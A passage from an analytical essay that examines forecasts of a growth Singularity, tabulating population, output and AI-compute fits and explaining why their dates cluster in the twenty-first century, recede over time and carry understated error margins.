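The feedback could also weaken over time. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the others will eventually hold back progress. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some new algorithms work well only in very large models. Local opposition is another obstacle. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

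Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. They think an acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. Companies can check quickly whether a program runs faster, so AI can get good at speeding up programs without learning to run a hospital or a building site.

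So far there is little sign of the wider effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year. World output is still growing at its usual pace of about 3% a year.

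However, one objection Davidson faced in 2021 has weakened. Critics said that if explosive growth were coming, some part of the economy should already be growing by 30% a year. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year. But Davidson noted that many small industries grow very fast for a while without affecting the world economy. High revenue also shows only that customers are buying AI. Nordhaus's productivity test is whether they produce more with it, and most of the executives had not yet seen that happen.

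## Why so many fits give the twenty-first century

Forecasters have dated the Singularity from population, output, share prices, turning points and computing power, and most of their dates fall between 2026 and 2100.

| Forecast | Data | Equation or rule | Date | Stated error | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population, year 1 to 1958 | Hyperbola, B = 1.01 | 2026 | ±5.5 years | About 8.3 billion people in October 2026, when the formula gives about 2,000 billion |
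| Kremer, 1993 | Population, 1,000,000 BC to 1990 | Growth proportional to population | About 2026, worked out from his slope | None | Population growth fell from 1.8% to about 1% |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output, 2 million BC to 2000 | Eras of exponential growth | 2067 to 2120, counting from 2020 | None | Slower growth than in his preferred model |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population from year 0, Dow Jones from 1790 | Power law with waves | 2052 | ±10 years | Population growth kept falling |
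| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing power per dollar | Double exponential and a threshold | 2045 | None | Slower gains than his formula gives |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Two lists of turning points | Hyperbola for events per year | 2027 and 2029 | None | No agreed way to count new events |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks, B = 0.55 | 2047 | ±16 years | Growth less than half the curve's |
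| Roodman, 2020 | Population, same years | The same, B = 0.56 | 2175 | Standard error 48 years | Population growth about 1% |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computation for training AI | Exponential trends and a threshold | 2052 | 8% by 2030, 78% by 2100 | Faster growth than she assumed |
| Davidson, 2021 | World output | Past changes in the growth rate, repeated | About 2083, for 30% growth | None | Output growth about 3% |
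| Yakovenko, 2025 | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023 | Hyperbola with the infinity removed | Peak in 2030 | None | Population may already exceed his peak |
| Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | Population, 1000 to 2020 | Hyperbola, B = 1 | 2084 | ±0.6 years | Growth below the curve's |
| Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | World GDP, 700 to 2018 | Hyperbola, B = 0.5 | 2048 | ±0.4 years | Growth less than half the curve's |

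The forecasts give similar dates for different events, so they agree less than they appear to. In Yakovenko's model, population peaks in the same decade in which it becomes infinite in von Foerster's. Cotra's date is when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI, and Davidson's is when output would be growing by 30% a year. Simple arithmetic explains much of the clustering in the dates.

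### Years left at modern growth rates

On a hyperbola, the number of years left until the singularity is 1 / (B × growth rate). The table gives the result for ordinary modern growth rates.

| Growth rate | Years left if B = 0.5 | Years left if B = 0.75 | Years left if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 200 | 133 | 100 |
| 2% a year | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| 3% a year | 67 | 44 | 33 |
| 4% a year | 50 | 33 | 25 |

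Most published values of B for population and output lie between about 0.5 and 1. With growth of 2–4% a year, the predicted date is 25 to 100 years after the forecast. A forecaster in 1960 would get a date between 1985 and 2060, and one in 2025 a date between 2050 and 2125. Most of each range is in the twenty-first century.

Even a fit that gets history badly wrong can give a date in the twenty-first century. Roodman also fitted his equation to world output per person, although he thought the model less suitable for it. When started in 10,000 BCE, the fitted model explodes at a median date of about 6800 BCE, so it misses nearly all of the history that followed. When started in 2019, the same model gives 2028, with a standard error of five years. Its B is 1.7, and output per person grew by about 2.4% a year in the 2010s, so the simple formula puts the singularity in about 2044.

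Growth was far below 1% for most of history, and on a hyperbola it reaches 2–4% only near the end, so growth this fast could be a sign that the end is near. But growth would also be this fast if it had sped up once, with industry, and then stayed steady. We would expect the fits to agree on the century in both cases, so we can't use their agreement to decide between them.

### Why the date recedes

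We learn more from whether the forecast date stays the same from year to year. On a hyperbola it does, but only because the growth rate keeps rising. The rate's percentage increase each year has to equal B times the rate itself. With B = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate must rise by 2% of itself, to 2.04%, the next year. If the rate stays at 2%, the forecast date moves one year later every year, and if the rate falls, the date moves later by more than a year each year.

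As world population growth has slowed, the calculated date of the singularity has moved later. With B = 1, the 1968 growth rate of 2.1% gives a date of about 2016. Bellina and colleagues report that population grew by about 75 million a year from 2020 to 2023, or 0.94% of 8 billion. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 2130.

The next table repeats the calculation for earlier periods, using the population estimates that Roodman compiled. For each period, it gives the year in which a straight line through the first and last values of 1/N reaches zero.

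| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 168, 190 | 1720 |
| 200 to 500 | 190, 190 | Never |
| 600 to 800 | 200, 220 | 2800 |
| 1000 to 1200 | 265, 360 | 1758 |
| 1500 to 1600 | 438, 556 | 1971 |
| 1600 to 1700 | 556, 603 | 2883 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 603, 1,042 | 1985 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1,042, 1,276 | 2093 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 1,276, 1,793 | 2019 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1,793, 2,528 | 2040 |
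| 1950 to 1970 | 2,528, 3,691 | 2013 |
| 1970 to 2000 | 3,691, 6,077 | 2046 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 6,077, 7,620 | 2094 |

All six periods since 1820 give a date in the twenty-first century, but no two neighbouring periods agree to within twenty years. The dates from periods up to 1970 look roughly like those of a noisy hyperbola. After that, the dates move 81 years later in half a century. Periods before 1820 give dates scattered over more than a thousand years, which matters for the boldest claim in the 1960 article.

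### Could Charlemagne have predicted it?

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could predict it to within about ten. If so, the curve would have pointed to the same date for over a thousand years.

The claim assumes that Charlemagne "had had Eq. 6", the formula N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left. The paper doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, but they make sense if the rulers also had the constants K and k from the 1960 fit. A ruler would then need only the world population in his or her own time to work out τ. Because k is almost 1, a 25% error in the population produces an error of about 25% in the years left, which is roughly 300 years for Charlemagne and 110 for Elizabeth.

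The table applies this to Roodman's population figures. The last column instead uses only two figures for each ruler, the one for the year 1 and the latest from the ruler's own time, and assumes that 1/N falls in a straight line.

| Forecaster and latest figure | Margin claimed | Date using the 1960 constants | Date using only earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 300 years | 1671 (356 years early) | 3381 (1,354 years late) |
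| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 110 years | 1941 (86 years early) | 2292 (265 years late) |
| Napoleon, 1820 | 30 years | 2001 (26 years early) | 2170 (143 years late) |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | 10 years | 2021 (6 years early) | 2075 (48 years late) |

With the 1960 constants, the errors come close to the claimed margins. Without them, every error is larger than the margin, and Charlemagne's is more than four times as large. The two-point line is cruder than a least-squares fit, as its late date for 1960 shows, but that can't explain an error of 1,354 years. Using only the sixteenth century would have given Elizabeth a better date, 1971, but the same approach a century later would have given 2883.

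Even the last column is generous, because the straight line assumes that B = 1, and the evidence for that value comes mostly from later centuries. Kremer's figures up to 1500 give a B of about 0.2 and growth of 0.06% a year, so by the formula the singularity would have been roughly 8,000 years away. The rulers would also have needed population figures that did not exist. Charlemagne's court did not know about the Americas, and the sources that von Foerster and his coauthors list for their graph date from 1906 to 1960.

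Published refits also count against the claim. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 has its singularity in 3130. Roodman refitted his model for a series of dates, using only the data before each one. For the earliest dates his software often failed to find a best fit, apparently because there were too few figures, and the results became stable only around 1500. So even with a computer and modern estimates, an economist could not reliably have made the forecast from data up to Charlemagne's time.

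Bellina and colleagues misread the passage. They take the 300 years as the time between Charlemagne and the singularity he would have predicted, which would put it in about 1100, and conclude that the predicted date depends heavily on the last observation. That conclusion is right, but the 1960 article claimed nearly the opposite.

### The same figures in different hands

The thirteen forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they don't come from thirteen independent sets of data. Kremer's population figures went into De Long's output series, which supplied most of Hanson's data and the output figures that Johansen and Sornette used. Roodman notes that published world population totals for the same year rarely differ by more than 30%. They agree partly because compilers copy one another.

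Roodman tried replacing his output series with De Long's, ending both in 2000. B fell from 0.60 to 0.52, which by itself should have made the date later, but the median moved nine years earlier, from 2031 to 2022. A likely reason is that De Long made a debatable adjustment to modern figures, multiplying growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year over the two centuries.

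Recent figures matter most for the date, even when the data go back thousands of years. If population follows a hyperbola with B = 1, moving the singularity from 2027 to 2047 without changing anything else lowers the curve's population by 2% in the year 1000, 8% in 1800 and 21% in 1950. Nobody knows the population of the year 1000 to within 2%, so medieval figures can't distinguish the two dates. The evidence must come from the last two centuries, mainly from 1800 to 1970, when growth was speeding up. All the population and output fits include most of those years, for which estimates differ much less than they do for antiquity.

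Yakovenko and Bellina et al. both use population data for 1800 to 1949 from Gapminder, a website that combines estimates from many sources. Their dates for the Singularity are still 54 years apart, mainly because they treated the recent slowdown differently.

Forecasters also choose which dates to put forward. Hanson compared his own model with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. Panov's first fit to his turning points gave the same year, and two of Johansen and Sornette's curves for the Dow Jones gave 2007 and 2009. None of these became a famous forecast. A date that has passed or is about to pass looks like a failure, so forecasters prefer other fits or change the method.

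Dates in the distant future get little attention either. Roodman credits François Meyer with proposing perhaps the first "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947. Meyer's evidence from human history was four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, they would shrink to zero between about 2170 and 2220, well after this century.

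### What the stated errors leave out

The error stated for a date usually measures how much the date would change if the data had different random scatter around the same curve. If that were the only uncertainty, different fits to the same quantity should give overlapping ranges. For population, Von Foerster and colleagues got 2026.87 ± 5.5, and Bellina and colleagues got 2084 ± 0.6. These dates are 57 years apart, about ten times the larger margin.

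Some of the margins of error are also too small. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues first settled on a date more or less informally and then fitted the other constants, because the full calculation would have been hard with a slide rule. If so, their margin for k doesn't include the uncertainty in the date. They gave k as 0.990 ± 0.009, but Johansen and Sornette got 1.9 when they let the date vary, a difference of about a hundred times that margin.

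Bellina and colleagues attribute their small margin of error for population partly to the large number of data points in the series. But compilers often fill the gaps between a few old estimates by interpolation, and the interpolated points can shrink the margin without adding information. Roodman avoided one popular database for this reason, warning that such figures can do harm when the aim is to model growth itself.

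Errors that come in runs, as they do in Roodman's model, also make the margin of error too small, because each new figure partly repeats the last. His preferred version, which uses figures every ten years after 1950, fails only his test for runs. His versions with yearly figures fail both that test and his test of whether the errors are spread as the model predicts.

Mathematical mistakes can also shift the date. To check their GDP curve, Bellina and colleagues calculate that it predicts growth of about 3.6% in the year after 2018, close to the actual 3%. But they dropped a factor of two when solving their equation. A curve with B = 0.5 that reaches infinity 27.7 years later must be growing by 1/(0.5 × 27.7), or 7.2% a year. If growth really were 3.6%, the singularity would come in about 2073 instead of 2048, a difference that the 0.4-year margin of error doesn't allow for.

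The largest omission is the chance that growth no longer follows the curve. Roodman acknowledges in a note that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. His 95% range for the median runs from 2031 to 2063. Read as a forecast of the explosion itself, that range leaves a 2.5% chance that it comes after 2063 or never comes. If the chance that growth has left the curve for good is more than 2.5%, the range has no upper end, and if it is more than 50%, there is no median year either.
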